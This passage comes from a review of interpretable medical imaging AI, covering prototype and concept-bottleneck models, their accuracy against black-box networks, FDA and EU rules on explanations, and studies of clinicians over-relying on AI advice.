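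Barnett and colleagues then had a radiologist mark the relevant part of the lesion's edge on just 30 images. During training, they penalized any prototype that matched outside the marked area. The marking took little expert labour, which partly answers the objection that interpretable models take too much work to build.

IAIA-BL examines a region that a radiologist has already selected and classifies the margin, or edge, of the mass. A circumscribed margin is sharp, an indistinct one is blurred, and a spiculated one has spikes running into the surrounding tissue. The network divides the region into 14 by 14 cells and compares them with 11 prototypes. For each prototype, it averages the nine best-matching cells, because a margin usually extends over more than one cell. It combines the averages into a score for each type of margin, and a short formula converts the three scores into a probability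 of cancer:

$$y = -16\,c - 10\,i + 6\,s \qquad\qquad P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(y - 155)/100}}$$

Here *c*, *i* and *s* are the scores for circumscribed, indistinct and spiculated margins. The table applies the formula to three invented masses. For each mass, the matching margin type scores 6 and the other two score −14.

| Margin of the mass | *c* | *i* | *s* | *y* | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
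| Circumscribed | 6 | −14 | −14 | −40 | 12% |
| Indistinct | −14 | 6 | −14 | 80 | 32% |
| Spiculated | −14 | −14 | 6 | 400 | 92% |

Even a formula with three terms can be misread if each term is considered alone. In the example, the indistinct mass comes out as more likely to be cancer than the circumscribed one, as a radiologist would expect. Yet the minus sign before 10*i* suggests that an indistinct margin counts against cancer, and Barnett and colleagues describe it that way. The discrepancy arises because the three scores tend to move together, since a mass that looks indistinct usually looks less circumscribed.

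The probability would rarely change a patient's care. Doctors recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of being malignant, so they would recommend one for all three invented masses. Barnett and colleagues make the same point about predictions of 5% and 95%. They hope the description of the margin will be more useful to the radiologist than the percentage.

### Concept bottlenecks

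A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named findings, called concepts, and then predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tests this design on 36,369 knee X-rays. The network predicts ten findings that clinicians use to assess osteoarthritis, and a second step converts them into a Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 for a healthy knee to 4 for severe disease.

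The main advantage is that a clinician can correct a finding and see how the grade changes. In this invented example, a model uses three findings, each rated from 0 to 3. It multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the results and rounds the total to the nearest grade. The clinician looks at the film, decides the joint space is only slightly narrowed and changes that rating from 2 to 1.

| Finding | Weight | Network's rating | Points | Corrected rating | Points |
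|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed joint space | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Bone spurs | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Hardened bone | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 2.7 (grade 3) | | 2.0 (grade 2) |

A heatmap over the knee could not have shown her that the network had overrated the narrowing, and she could not have corrected the map to get a new grade. The list also shows how much the disputed finding matters. Changing "hardened bone" from 1 to 0 would have brought the original total to 2.4, which is grade 2, so that finding was decisive as well.

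The correction helps only if the clinician is right. The new grade also depends partly on her own reading, so if she expected grade 2 and the model outputs grade 2 after her correction, she has not received an independent second opinion. Software could reduce the risk that she treats it as one by displaying the original grade beside the corrected one.

Concept labels take time to collect. Some newer models avoid this by using a vision-language model, which can score how well an image fits a phrase such as "narrowed joint space". This makes it easy to add concepts, but the scores come from another black box, and someone has to check that it recognizes the finding in medical images.

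### Simple comparisons and additive models

Developers can also limit a model to a comparison that radiologists already make. AsymMirai, published in 2024, predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer from differences between her left and right breasts. It reuses the early layers of Mirai, a black-box risk model, aligns the features of the two breasts, and bases its score on where they differ most. A radiologist can then look at the same two places. However, the software compares learned features that a person couldn't measure by hand. Previous surgery or uneven positioning can also make the breasts look different.

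With tabular data, a person can read the entire model. An additive model gives each variable its own curve and adds up the values:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{asthma}) + \dots$$

Here *p* is the patient's risk and *b* is a constant. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues published a model of this kind for pneumonia, with some extra terms for pairs of variables. It contained the asthma error described earlier.

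Suppose a patient's risk of death would be 10% without asthma, and the asthma term is −0.7. That term halves the odds, so the predicted risk falls to about 5%. A doctor sees the negative number beside "asthma", realizes it reflects the intensive care asthma patients received, and can ask the developers to set the term to zero. The prediction then returns to 10%, and nothing else in the model changes.

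The repair may be incomplete. If the model also includes a variable for inhaler use, that term may include part of the same misleading benefit, and retraining the model without asthma would probably move more of it there, so someone has to look for such substitutes. Still, because every term has a name, the doctor can find the error without knowing in advance what to look for. As we saw, heatmap users had great difficulty finding shortcuts they hadn't been told about.

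### Accuracy compared with black boxes

Chen and colleagues trained six versions of ProtoPNet to classify bird images and compared each with an ordinary network built on the same early layers, reporting the percentage of correct classifications. Barnett and colleagues made a similar comparison for breast masses and reported AUROCs.

| Task | Early layers | Interpretable model | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
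| Bird species | VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| Bird species | VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| Bird species | ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| Bird species | ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Bird species | DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Bird species | DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Margin of a breast mass | VGG-16 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Malignancy of a breast mass | VGG-16 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than the black box with two of the older networks and less accurate with the other four, by up to 3.5 percentage points. This fits Rudin's modest claim that interpretable models are not always less accurate, but a hospital choosing among these six networks would often have had to accept lower accuracy to get an interpretable model.

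Chen and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by adding the scores of three ProtoPNets. The combined model reached 84.8%, about as good as some of the best black boxes at the time. It is still readable in principle, but with ten prototypes per species in each network, it has up to 30 prototypes for one species and 6,000 in all. Someone who wanted to know why the model chose one sparrow species over another would have up to 60 comparisons to check.

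The mammography comparison is closer to clinical practice, but its malignancy test included only 75 masses, and the 95% confidence interval for IAIA-BL's AUROC runs from 0.74 to 0.94. The black box had an unfair advantage because Barnett and colleagues chose the version that was most accurate on the test images. Radiologists who estimated the probability of cancer for the same masses reached an AUROC of 0.91. They had more information than the model, but they worked on ordinary monitors and do not normally make such estimates.

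The selection of cases also made the task easier. Of the 1,136 images, Barnett and colleagues excluded 579 in which surrounding tissue obscured the margin and 41 with small lobes along the edge. More than half of the original images were of a type the model could not classify. An obscured margin usually means the patient needs more imaging, so leaving these cases out was reasonable for an experiment. In a clinic, however, the software would need to recognize such a mass before applying one of its three labels.

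*Concept Bottleneck Models* also reports accuracy competitive with ordinary networks on the knee films. Not all these results are independent support for Rudin's position, because she co-authored both prototype papers. Comparisons by groups with no stake in the method would be more persuasive, although her involvement doesn't make the numbers wrong.

### What a readable step leaves hidden

A prototype network shows that one patch resembles another without showing in what respect. Two patches of a mammogram may match because both contain spikes or because they are equally bright, but the spikes are the obvious explanation to a radiologist. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate method to explain the prototypes, which means the interpretable model itself needs a post hoc explanation.

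The network can also match on features that people cannot see. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that changes too small for a person to notice could alter which image patches ProtoPNet scored as similar. Even JPEG compression affected the scores. Hospitals that compress their images differently could therefore get different matches for films that look identical to doctors.

Prototype models still need a heatmap. The model compares lists of numbers on a coarse grid, so it must enlarge a map of the similarity scores to show where the matching patch lies in the image. Chen and colleagues draw a box around the top 5% of the enlarged map. As with Grad-CAM, parts of the image outside the box may have contributed to the match.

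Barnett and colleagues measured how much of the most strongly matching area fell inside the lesion, and how much fell on the part of the margin that the radiologist had marked as relevant. For IAIA-BL, 94% was inside the lesion, compared with 51% for the ordinary ProtoPNet and 45% for Grad-CAM maps of the black box. Only 41% fell on the marked part of the margin, though this was well above the 24% and 21% for the other two. IAIA-BL's training had penalized matches in the wrong place, so a high score partly confirms that the penalty worked.

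Barnett and colleagues conclude from these figures that the black box uses information from outside the lesion. Their evidence for that network is a set of Grad-CAM maps, and they acknowledge that such maps may not match what the network actually computes. The black box may well use the surrounding tissue, but altering that tissue and checking whether the output changes would be a better test.

Concept bottlenecks have a different weakness, which is that a concept's number can carry more information than its name suggests. When developers train both steps together, the network tries to minimize

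$$\text{error in the diagnosis} + \lambda \times \text{error in the concepts}$$

A small λ lets the network distort the concepts if that improves the diagnosis. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same knee films and acknowledges that its results depend heavily on λ. Both papers set λ to 1 for the knee films and 0.01 for bird photographs.

The corrected knee from the earlier example shows how this could mislead a doctor. Its true ratings are 1, 2 and 1, for a total of 2.0. Suppose the network detects that the film comes from a hospital with many severe cases and adds 0.4 to every rating. The screen still shows the rounded ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but the second step uses 1.4, 2.4 and 1.4. The total rises to 2.6, so the patient gets grade 3 because of the hospital. The developers could prevent this by passing only the rounded ratings to the second step, though this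 might reduce accuracy.

Rounding would not help if the network had learned the concept from a shortcut. A chest radiograph model might have a concept called "air around the lung" and predict it from the chest drain. The doctor would see a sensible finding leading to a diagnosis of collapsed lung, with no mention of the drain. A plausible heatmap can hide a shortcut in the same way, but with a named finding the doctor can at least check whether it is present.

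Experts may also disagree about the concept. In earlier studies cited by Barnett and colleagues, radiologists agreed with one another on mass margins at between 0.48 and 0.65, corrected for chance. IAIA-BL reached 0.74 with the radiologist who labelled its images. This comparison favours the model, because it had learned from that radiologist's labels and the radiologists in the earlier studies had not.

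Grote questions whether the line between interpretable and post hoc is clear. He asks whether a map built into a network's last layers is more faithful or robust than one added afterwards. This question has a definite answer for the last steps of IAIA-BL, because the malignancy score depends only on the similarity scores. It is harder to answer for the deep network that produces those scores.

### Whether readable models reduce over-reliance

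A prototype network could help a doctor catch more errors because a bad match may be easy to see. If the software labels a smooth mass "spiculated" and shows a spiky prototype beside it, the radiologist can quickly reject the comparison. But a match that looks good could also make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive, as a well-placed heatmap can.

Barnett and colleagues left reader studies to future work, so their results don't settle this. The closest evidence in the reader experiments is the Johns Hopkins trial, in which physicians who saw a comparison film resisted wrong advice about as poorly as those who saw a box. But those films did not come from a prototype network, and each showed a whole typical case instead of matching one part of the image, which gives the reader less to check.

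Grote cites a 2021 experiment outside medicine, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, as evidence that people struggle to detect faults even in simple interpretable models because they have too much information to process. A busy radiologist might similarly ignore 11 similarity scores and read only the final percentage. Grote therefore says that developers still have to show that case-based models reduce diagnostic errors, and do so better than existing explanation methods.

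The interpretability of these models may be more useful before doctors start using them. Barnett and colleagues suggest that experts can inspect all the prototypes and delete those that do not correspond to a medical feature. An expert can review 11 prototypes in an afternoon, without the time pressure of seeing patients. Heatmap methods provide no such list, so a reviewer must look at many individual maps and guess what they have in common.

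### Accuracy or benefit to patients

Even if interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, they might still be better for patients. The philosopher Alex John London argues that a general preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply that a general preference for accuracy could be just as harmful.

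They argue that patients benefit only if doctors use a system's advice well. Experts often reject an algorithm after seeing it make a small mistake, even if it outperforms them, and are more likely to do so when they find it opaque. Some clinicians also want software only to point out suspicious regions, and may then care more about understanding it than about its accuracy.

A rough calculation shows when this argument would succeed. Suppose doctors are right in 75% of cases on their own. They follow the system's advice in a share *f* of cases and otherwise use their own judgement. If the system is right in a share *A* of cases, and doctors cannot tell its good advice from its bad, then

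$$\text{share of correct diagnoses} = f \times A + (1 - f) \times 0.75$$

A black box that is right 90% of the time and followed in 40% of cases gives 81% correct diagnoses. An interpretable model that is right 87% of the time would match that figure if doctors followed it in 50% of cases and would reach 83.4% if they followed it in 70%. So a modest rise in use could make up for a three-point loss in accuracy. If doctors followed both systems equally often, the black box would give more correct diagnoses.

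Hatherley and colleagues give reasons to expect greater use of interpretable systems, but they do not measure how large the increase would be. They also use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, so the benefit they describe might come from any explanation that doctors find convincing. The head CT trial described earlier gives their argument some support because its annotations reduced the rejection of correct advice, although those annotations were not the readable steps of an interpretable model.

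Following the system's advice more often is also harmful if the system is less accurate than the doctor. If doctors are right 90% of the time and the system 85%, raising the share of followed advice from 40% to 70% lowers overall accuracy from 88% to 86.5%. IAIA-BL did worse than the radiologists in its malignancy test, so a radiologist who deferred to it more often would probably make more mistakes. It could help only by showing radiologists which of its outputs to reject, which the formula assumes does not happen.

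Patients may not share the preference for interpretability. Hatherley and colleagues mention a citizens' jury study in which participants valued interpretability over accuracy less often in healthcare than in other settings. This is awkward for their position, though we cannot infer from the jurors' preferences which kind of system would lead to better treatment.

*The Allure of Simplicity* is more favorable to interpretable models than its title suggests. Grote considers them the most promising response to opacity, provided that further studies confirm their benefits. He wants to know how much less accurate they are, and whether the case-based approach would work for diseases whose signs doctors do not yet understand well. A prototype of a spiculated margin is useful because radiologists already know what spikes mean. If a network found a new sign of disease, a doctor looking at the matching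 patches might have no way to judge it.

Grote would nonetheless accept somewhat lower accuracy for a model that performs consistently in different hospitals. He suspects that black boxes owe part of their lead on standard test sets to fitting those sets too closely, and that models restricted to medical knowledge may hold up better elsewhere. Only external validation can test this. Barnett and colleagues trained and tested IAIA-BL only on images from Duke University's health system, so we do not know whether it would keep its accuracy at another hospital.

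## What regulators, hospitals and journals accept as evidence

Regulators, journal reviewers and hospital buyers judge medical software before most doctors see its heatmaps. Like doctors, they can be persuaded by a heatmap that highlights a plausible area, and they may see only the examples the developer picked. American and European rules do not treat such a heatmap as proof that a model is sound, but they largely leave developers to decide how to test the model.

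### Image software and independent review in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, unless the software qualifies for an exemption that Congress created in 2016 for some clinical decision support. Exempt software must meet four criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or practice guidelines.
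- It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's 2022 interpretation of these criteria drew criticism, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated 29 January and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. The FDA still listed it as final in early September.

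Software must meet all four criteria to avoid regulation as a device, and a program that analyses radiographs fails the first. The FDA specifically mentions programs that identify abnormal structures or locate a suspected nodule. A pneumonia detector therefore remains a regulated device even if a company tries to meet the fourth criterion by adding a heatmap that appears to show the basis for the output. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis. If the same software analysed the image to produce those findings, the requirements would apply.

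The fourth criterion still shows what the FDA means by the basis of a recommendation. The agency recommends telling clinicians what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how the developers built it, which patients supplied the data and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected inputs for the individual patient. Its recommendation should rest on information whose meaning the clinician can understand independently. Clinicians can understand a glucose result this way, but not a grid of learned image features. Cinà and colleagues drew a similar distinction between health records and pixels. The FDA's recommendations do not suggest that marking a region of an image would be enough.

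The FDA also does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. The agency links this to automation bias, which it divides into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because the software gave no prompt). Readers in the Nottingham study made errors of omission when they missed extra cancers with the tool.

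Exempt software may still use the results of image-analysis software. The FDA counts statements such as "twelve CAD annotations are present" (CAD is computer-aided detection) as medical information, so an exempt program could recommend a follow-up scan based on a regulated program's false finding. The doctor could check whether the recommendation follows from the finding, but would have to look at the image to discover that the finding was wrong.

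### Heatmaps in the FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

For software that does count as a device, the most relevant document is the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), published on 7 January 2025. In early 2026, the FDA listed it among the lower-priority documents it planned to finalize. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. Even final guidance generally contains recommendations, not binding rules.

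The FDA mentions heatmaps as displays that a user may be able to turn on or off, and recommends that companies describe how such options might affect the user's decisions. In an appendix on transparency, it says that explainability tools and visualizations can increase a user's confidence in an output, but "could also significantly mislead users" unless companies design them well and validate them for their intended users. The agency therefore accepts the critics' main worry. But it asks only for "appropriate testing" there, so a company could choose a weight randomization test, a reader experiment or a satisfaction survey, which measure different things.

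The FDA also treats greater trust as a benefit. It says appropriate transparency information more than doubles people's willingness to use a device, and that model cards (short standardized summaries of a model) can increase trust and understanding. But a company could report that its heatmap made doctors more willing to use a product even if the product was less accurate than the doctors.

The FDA relies on test data rather than explanations to catch shortcuts. It warns that a model may learn features found only in the study data, especially when patients from different groups come from different sites, as happened with the pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues examined. Because people may not be able to understand the variables in a complex model, the FDA stresses the quality, diversity and quantity of the test data. It also recommends reporting results separately for different sites,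 scanners and groups of patients. Separate results would have exposed the gap in performance between collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain only if someone had recorded the drains.

### What a reader study can hide

For software that helps doctors interpret images, the FDA says the main evidence usually comes from a reader study, in which the intended users read cases with and without the device. This is a better basis for approval than a few persuasive saliency maps, because it measures diagnoses. Babic and colleagues recommend a similar approach. They want regulators to look at how a device performs when its users work with it, and to demand more clinical trials for riskier devices, instead of requiring explanations.

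However, a study that compares unaided reading with the complete product can't show what the heatmap adds. Suppose readers are right in 80% of cases on their own. With the software's output but no heatmap, they are right in 90% of cases when the output is correct and 40% when it is wrong. Adding a heatmap makes them follow the output more often, so these figures become 92% and 30%. The table gives their overall accuracy for two rates of wrong output.

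| Share of outputs that are wrong | Unaided | Output alone | Output with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, in the company's study | 80% | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| 30%, at a new hospital | 80% | 75.0% | 73.4% |

The company's study would show a gain of 5.8 percentage points, which might support approval. It would not show that nearly all of the gain came from the output, or that the heatmap made readers worse at rejecting wrong advice. At the new hospital, the doctors would do worse with the software than without it, and the heatmap would add to the harm. These figures are invented, but Chapagai and colleagues found that well over 30% of flags were false at every site they tested. To separate the effects of the output and the heatmap, the company would need a third group that sees the output alone. The Michigan trial included this comparison and found that heatmaps did not significantly reduce the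 harm from biased advice.

The FDA recommends that companies finalize their study protocol and statistical analysis plan before the study begins, and keep developers from seeing the test data. It also warns that telling users about a serious risk may not be enough to control it. A note saying that a heatmap may be misleading would therefore be a weak defence if a reader study showed that doctors followed the heatmap anyway.

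Babic and colleagues also point out that requiring explanations might exclude the most accurate image classifiers, if regulators approved only models that a simpler model could approximate well. They make an exception for decisions that raise questions of fairness, such as using predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. For these decisions they would prefer an interpretable model even if it were less accurate, because patients are owed a known procedure, which a heatmap over the kidneys would not supply.

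Devices that generate text raise similar problems, because written explanations can mislead doctors too, as Kayser and colleagues found. The FDA has only begun to discuss these problems. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices built with generative AI, which is neither draft guidance nor policy and is open for comment until 19 October. According to The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), one idea in the paper is a "competency assessment" modelled on physician training, which would combine benchmarks with clinical confirmation.

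### Duties to explain in the European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. Most diagnostic image software meets these conditions. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to explanations, and none mentions heatmaps.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and the measures for human oversight. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. On a plain reading, a company must describe a heatmap if its system offers one, but does not have to add one.

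Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools, and to disregard or override it. A heatmap could be one of these tools, but if it makes doctors follow wrong advice more often, it works against the article's purpose.

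Awareness of automation bias may not reduce it much, since the videos in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment made no significant difference to radiologists' errors. If a company can show only that it warned users about over-reliance, it has weak evidence that they can resist wrong output.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include triaging emergency patients but not ordinary diagnostic software, which is high-risk because it is a medical device. If a program misread a patient's radiograph, the patient would usually have no claim under Article 86.

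Where the right does apply, the explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. A hospital might tell a patient that software rated her symptoms as less urgent than other people's, that the nurse accepted the rating, and that she therefore waited three hours. This explains the decision without explaining the software's internal calculations. A heatmap alone would cover neither the system's role nor the main elements of the decision, since it does not show who decided what or whether anyone checked the output. Lawmakers can therefore require an explanation of a decision without requiring any post hoc explanation of a network.

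The 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices, so Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind them. Devices already on the market by then will generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which these articles would not apply to them directly, so the present wording may never govern companies' heatmaps.

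### FUTURE-AI, CLAIM and DECIDE-AI

Voluntary guidelines are more specific about explanations. *FUTURE-AI* (2025), developed by 117 experts from 50 countries, makes explainability one of six principles for trustworthy medical AI, alongside fairness, universality, traceability, usability and robustness. Under the guideline, developers should first work out with the intended users whether they need explanations and what kind. They should then use computational methods to test whether the explanations are correct, and study how the explanations affect users' satisfaction, confidence and clinical performance.

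The FUTURE-AI experts also want developers to look for explanations that make no clinical sense, that change with small amounts of noise, or that raise users' confidence unreasonably. A study that measured only satisfaction would miss the last problem, over-trust, or even count it as a success. Following this advice would require combining technical tests like those of Arun and colleagues with an experiment that includes wrong outputs.

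CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, is for people who write and review research papers. Mongan, Moy and Kahn published it in 2020, and a revised version appeared in 2024. One item covers methods of explanation, such as saliency maps, and how the researchers validated them. The validation requirement is useful to reviewers because a paper that only names Grad-CAM and prints a few maps does not meet it. But a paper can satisfy the item by clearly describing a poor validation, because CLAIM covers only reporting.

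DECIDE-AI (Vasey and colleagues, 2022) is a reporting guideline for early studies of decision support in real clinical settings. Researchers should report how they presented the output to users, how often users agreed with it, why users departed from it, and whether it changed their minds. They should also report the system's errors and how users' performance changed with experience. The guideline has no separate item for explainability, but these records are better suited to detecting over-reliance than asking doctors whether they found a heatmap helpful.

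### A few chosen images in a journal

Many published explanations have met a much lower standard. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2023), Nauta and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods, mostly from large AI conferences. One in three evaluated its method only with examples that readers had to judge for themselves, and only one in five tested it with users. These were not medical papers, but medical researchers often borrow such methods and may assume that someone has already tested them.

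*Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (2022), a systematic review of 68 papers published between 2012 and 2021, found that developers barely considered the clinicians who would use their explanations. None of the papers reported research with users before the design began, and only a few included tests of their claims with users afterwards.

A worked example shows why chosen images are such weak evidence. Suppose a network's heatmaps look right on only 40% of its test images. If the researchers drew four images at random, the chance that all four maps would look right is

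$$0.4^4 \approx 0.026$$

or about 1 in 40. With maps that look right 95% of the time, the chance would be 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 81%. Four good maps drawn at random would therefore be strong evidence for the better network, with a likelihood ratio of about 32. But authors with 200 test images and the worse network still have about 80 good maps to choose from. If they pick the four best, the reviewer sees four good maps in either case, and the likelihood ratio is 1. The pictures then carry no information about how often the maps look right.

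Drawing the images at random only stops authors from choosing flattering examples. A reviewer who sees 100 random saliency maps can estimate how often such maps look plausible, but not how faithfully they reflect what the model used or whether they differ between right and wrong predictions.

Reporting numbers doesn't help if reviewers accept a paper's description of them without question. The paper on the browser-based cancer classifier described earlier reported the low overlap that undercut its own claims, so a reviewer could have objected to the wording without running any new tests. A reviewer who sees the coloured maps before the number may be less likely to object.

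### What a hospital can learn before buying

A hospital considering an AI product can read its labelling and, in the United States, a public summary of the evidence behind its authorization. The FDA's draft guidance recommends that the labelling explain any visualizations that add context to the output. It also recommends that the labelling give the product's known limitations, its performance in important subgroups, and measures such as sensitivity, specificity and likelihood ratios, with confidence intervals. A buyer could combine these measures with the hospital's own rate of disease to estimate how many flags would be false.

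For the public summary, the agency instead recommends including the type of model, the size and source of the datasets, how the company kept the test data separate from the training data, the statistical confidence of the predictions and plans for updates. These recommendations do not cover visualizations. A summary could follow all of them and still contain no information about how the company produced or tested its heatmap, so the hospital would have to ask for the labelling or the underlying study.

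Under US regulations, radiology triage software alerts doctors to urgent scans but does not mark or direct attention to a specific location in the original image. Public summaries for Aidoc's BriefCase, a triage product, describe the small preview images that accompany its alerts as informational and not for diagnostic use. Detection software does mark suspicious regions, and its makers must test whether it improves the performance of doctors reading the scans. If a hospital lets its doctors treat a triage product's preview as a diagnosis, it is using the product in a way that the maker's evidence does not cover.

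*To buy or not to buy* (the ECLAIR guidelines; Omoumi and colleagues, 2021) helps radiology departments evaluate commercial AI. Its questions cover a product's clinical relevance, performance and validation, usability and integration, legal status, and cost and support. A heatmap in a sales demonstration doesn't answer any of them. It may also distract the buyer from asking about validation, since a vendor can produce an impressive map for any film the software happens to read correctly.

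## What clinicians and reviewers need to know, and how to check a heatmap

Neither clinicians nor reviewers can do their job by looking at a heatmap alone, but they need to know different things about it. A clinician reading a film has a minute or two to decide about one patient and cannot run tests on the network. A reviewer assessing a company's file can ask for the test data, and must decide whether the product is good enough for thousands of patients.

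### What a clinician needs at the workstation

A competent user knows which method produced the map, because the meaning of a blank area depends on it. Grad-CAM leaves evidence against the diagnosis blank, and integrated gradients with a black baseline leaves the dark air around a collapsed lung blank. A box may come from a network trained to locate the disease, in which case the box is part of the network's output and doesn't explain how the network produced it. If the vendor cannot name the method, the clinician cannot tell what the map's marked and blank areas mean.

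The user should also be able to state that the map marks a place without identifying what the network detected there or establishing that the output is right. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises confirming the finding independently even when the heatmap is in the correct place. Sometimes two methods disagree badly, with one marking a mass in the lung and the other the edge of the film. A radiologist who chose the map that fit their own impression would be showing confirmation bias. They should instead judge the film independently, consult the validation data and report the discrepancy to the vendor.

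Clinicians also need to know the tool's error rate on patients like the one they are examining, which can differ greatly from the advertised average. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators used an ultrasound tool while scanning the same five patients. The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Five patients are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that published accuracy may not hold for a different operator.

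A missed finding is the hardest error to recognize because the software usually shows no map for it. A clinician has to treat "no alert" as a test result with its own error rate. Some systems also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) notes that researchers often assume clinicians will then decide exactly as they would without AI, although knowing that the system has abstained may affect their decisions. An empty screen could mean that the software found nothing, withheld a prediction or never analysed the film, and the user needs to know which.

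### What doctors learn from using a tool

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether clinicians discover a tool's weaknesses through experience. The participants were 223 people on the online platform Prolific who said they worked as doctors. In two experiments, each participant decided whether to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, and saw after every decision whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was wrong, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

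| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Share treated, "highly sensitive" patients | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| Share treated, "less sensitive" patients | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Doctors' rating of the drug for "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Doctors' rating of the drug for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
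| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the second experiment, the doctors believed that the false classification was correct and that a useless drug worked. A rough calculation suggests why they didn't notice either mistake. The average doctor treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 11 of the others. With a 70% recovery rate, about 16 treated patients in the first group and 8 in the second would recover. The recovery rate is the same in both groups, but a doctor who remembers successes would remember twice as many from the first. To discover that the drug did nothing, doctors had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but because they followed the AI, they left only about seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

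In the first experiment, neither the doctors' attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they treated patients. So asking doctors whether they trust a tool would have done little to identify those most likely to follow its mistakes.

The experiments used no images or heatmaps. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to the AI may be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing about the disease. This is a better defence of the early decisions than of the ratings doctors gave after seeing 60 outcomes. A radiologist may get even less feedback, since nobody routinely investigates a patient whose film both the software and the radiologist classified as normal.

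This gap also limits a proposal by Filippo Pesapane, first author of the Milan mammography trial. His opinion article *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* suggests writing one line each time the radiologist overrules the software or the software overrules the radiologist. After a year, the department could use the log to see where the tool fails locally. Keeping the log takes little effort, but it leaves out cases in which the software was wrong and the radiologist agreed, which are the cases that over-reliance produces. To find those, the department would also need to follow up a random sample of agreements.

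### Performance on similar cases

Software could display the error rate rather than leave clinicians to discover it. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend showing how the system performed on past cases that resemble the current one. They cite a study of 272 people in which this information improved decisions but a statement of overall accuracy did not.

The participants were apparently not clinicians. The study seems to be the one Behzad, Gurney and colleagues had already published as *Beyond Predictions* (2025), since the number of participants, the five conditions and four of the authors match. In that study, American adults from Prolific were given facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, and guessed whether the person earned more than $80,000. The AI was right 80% of the time.

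| Information shown | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI, which the researchers had recruited separately. Showing accuracy for similar people helped no more than showing an ordinary confidence score, and participants who saw it got only about one more answer in 40 right than those who saw the prediction alone.

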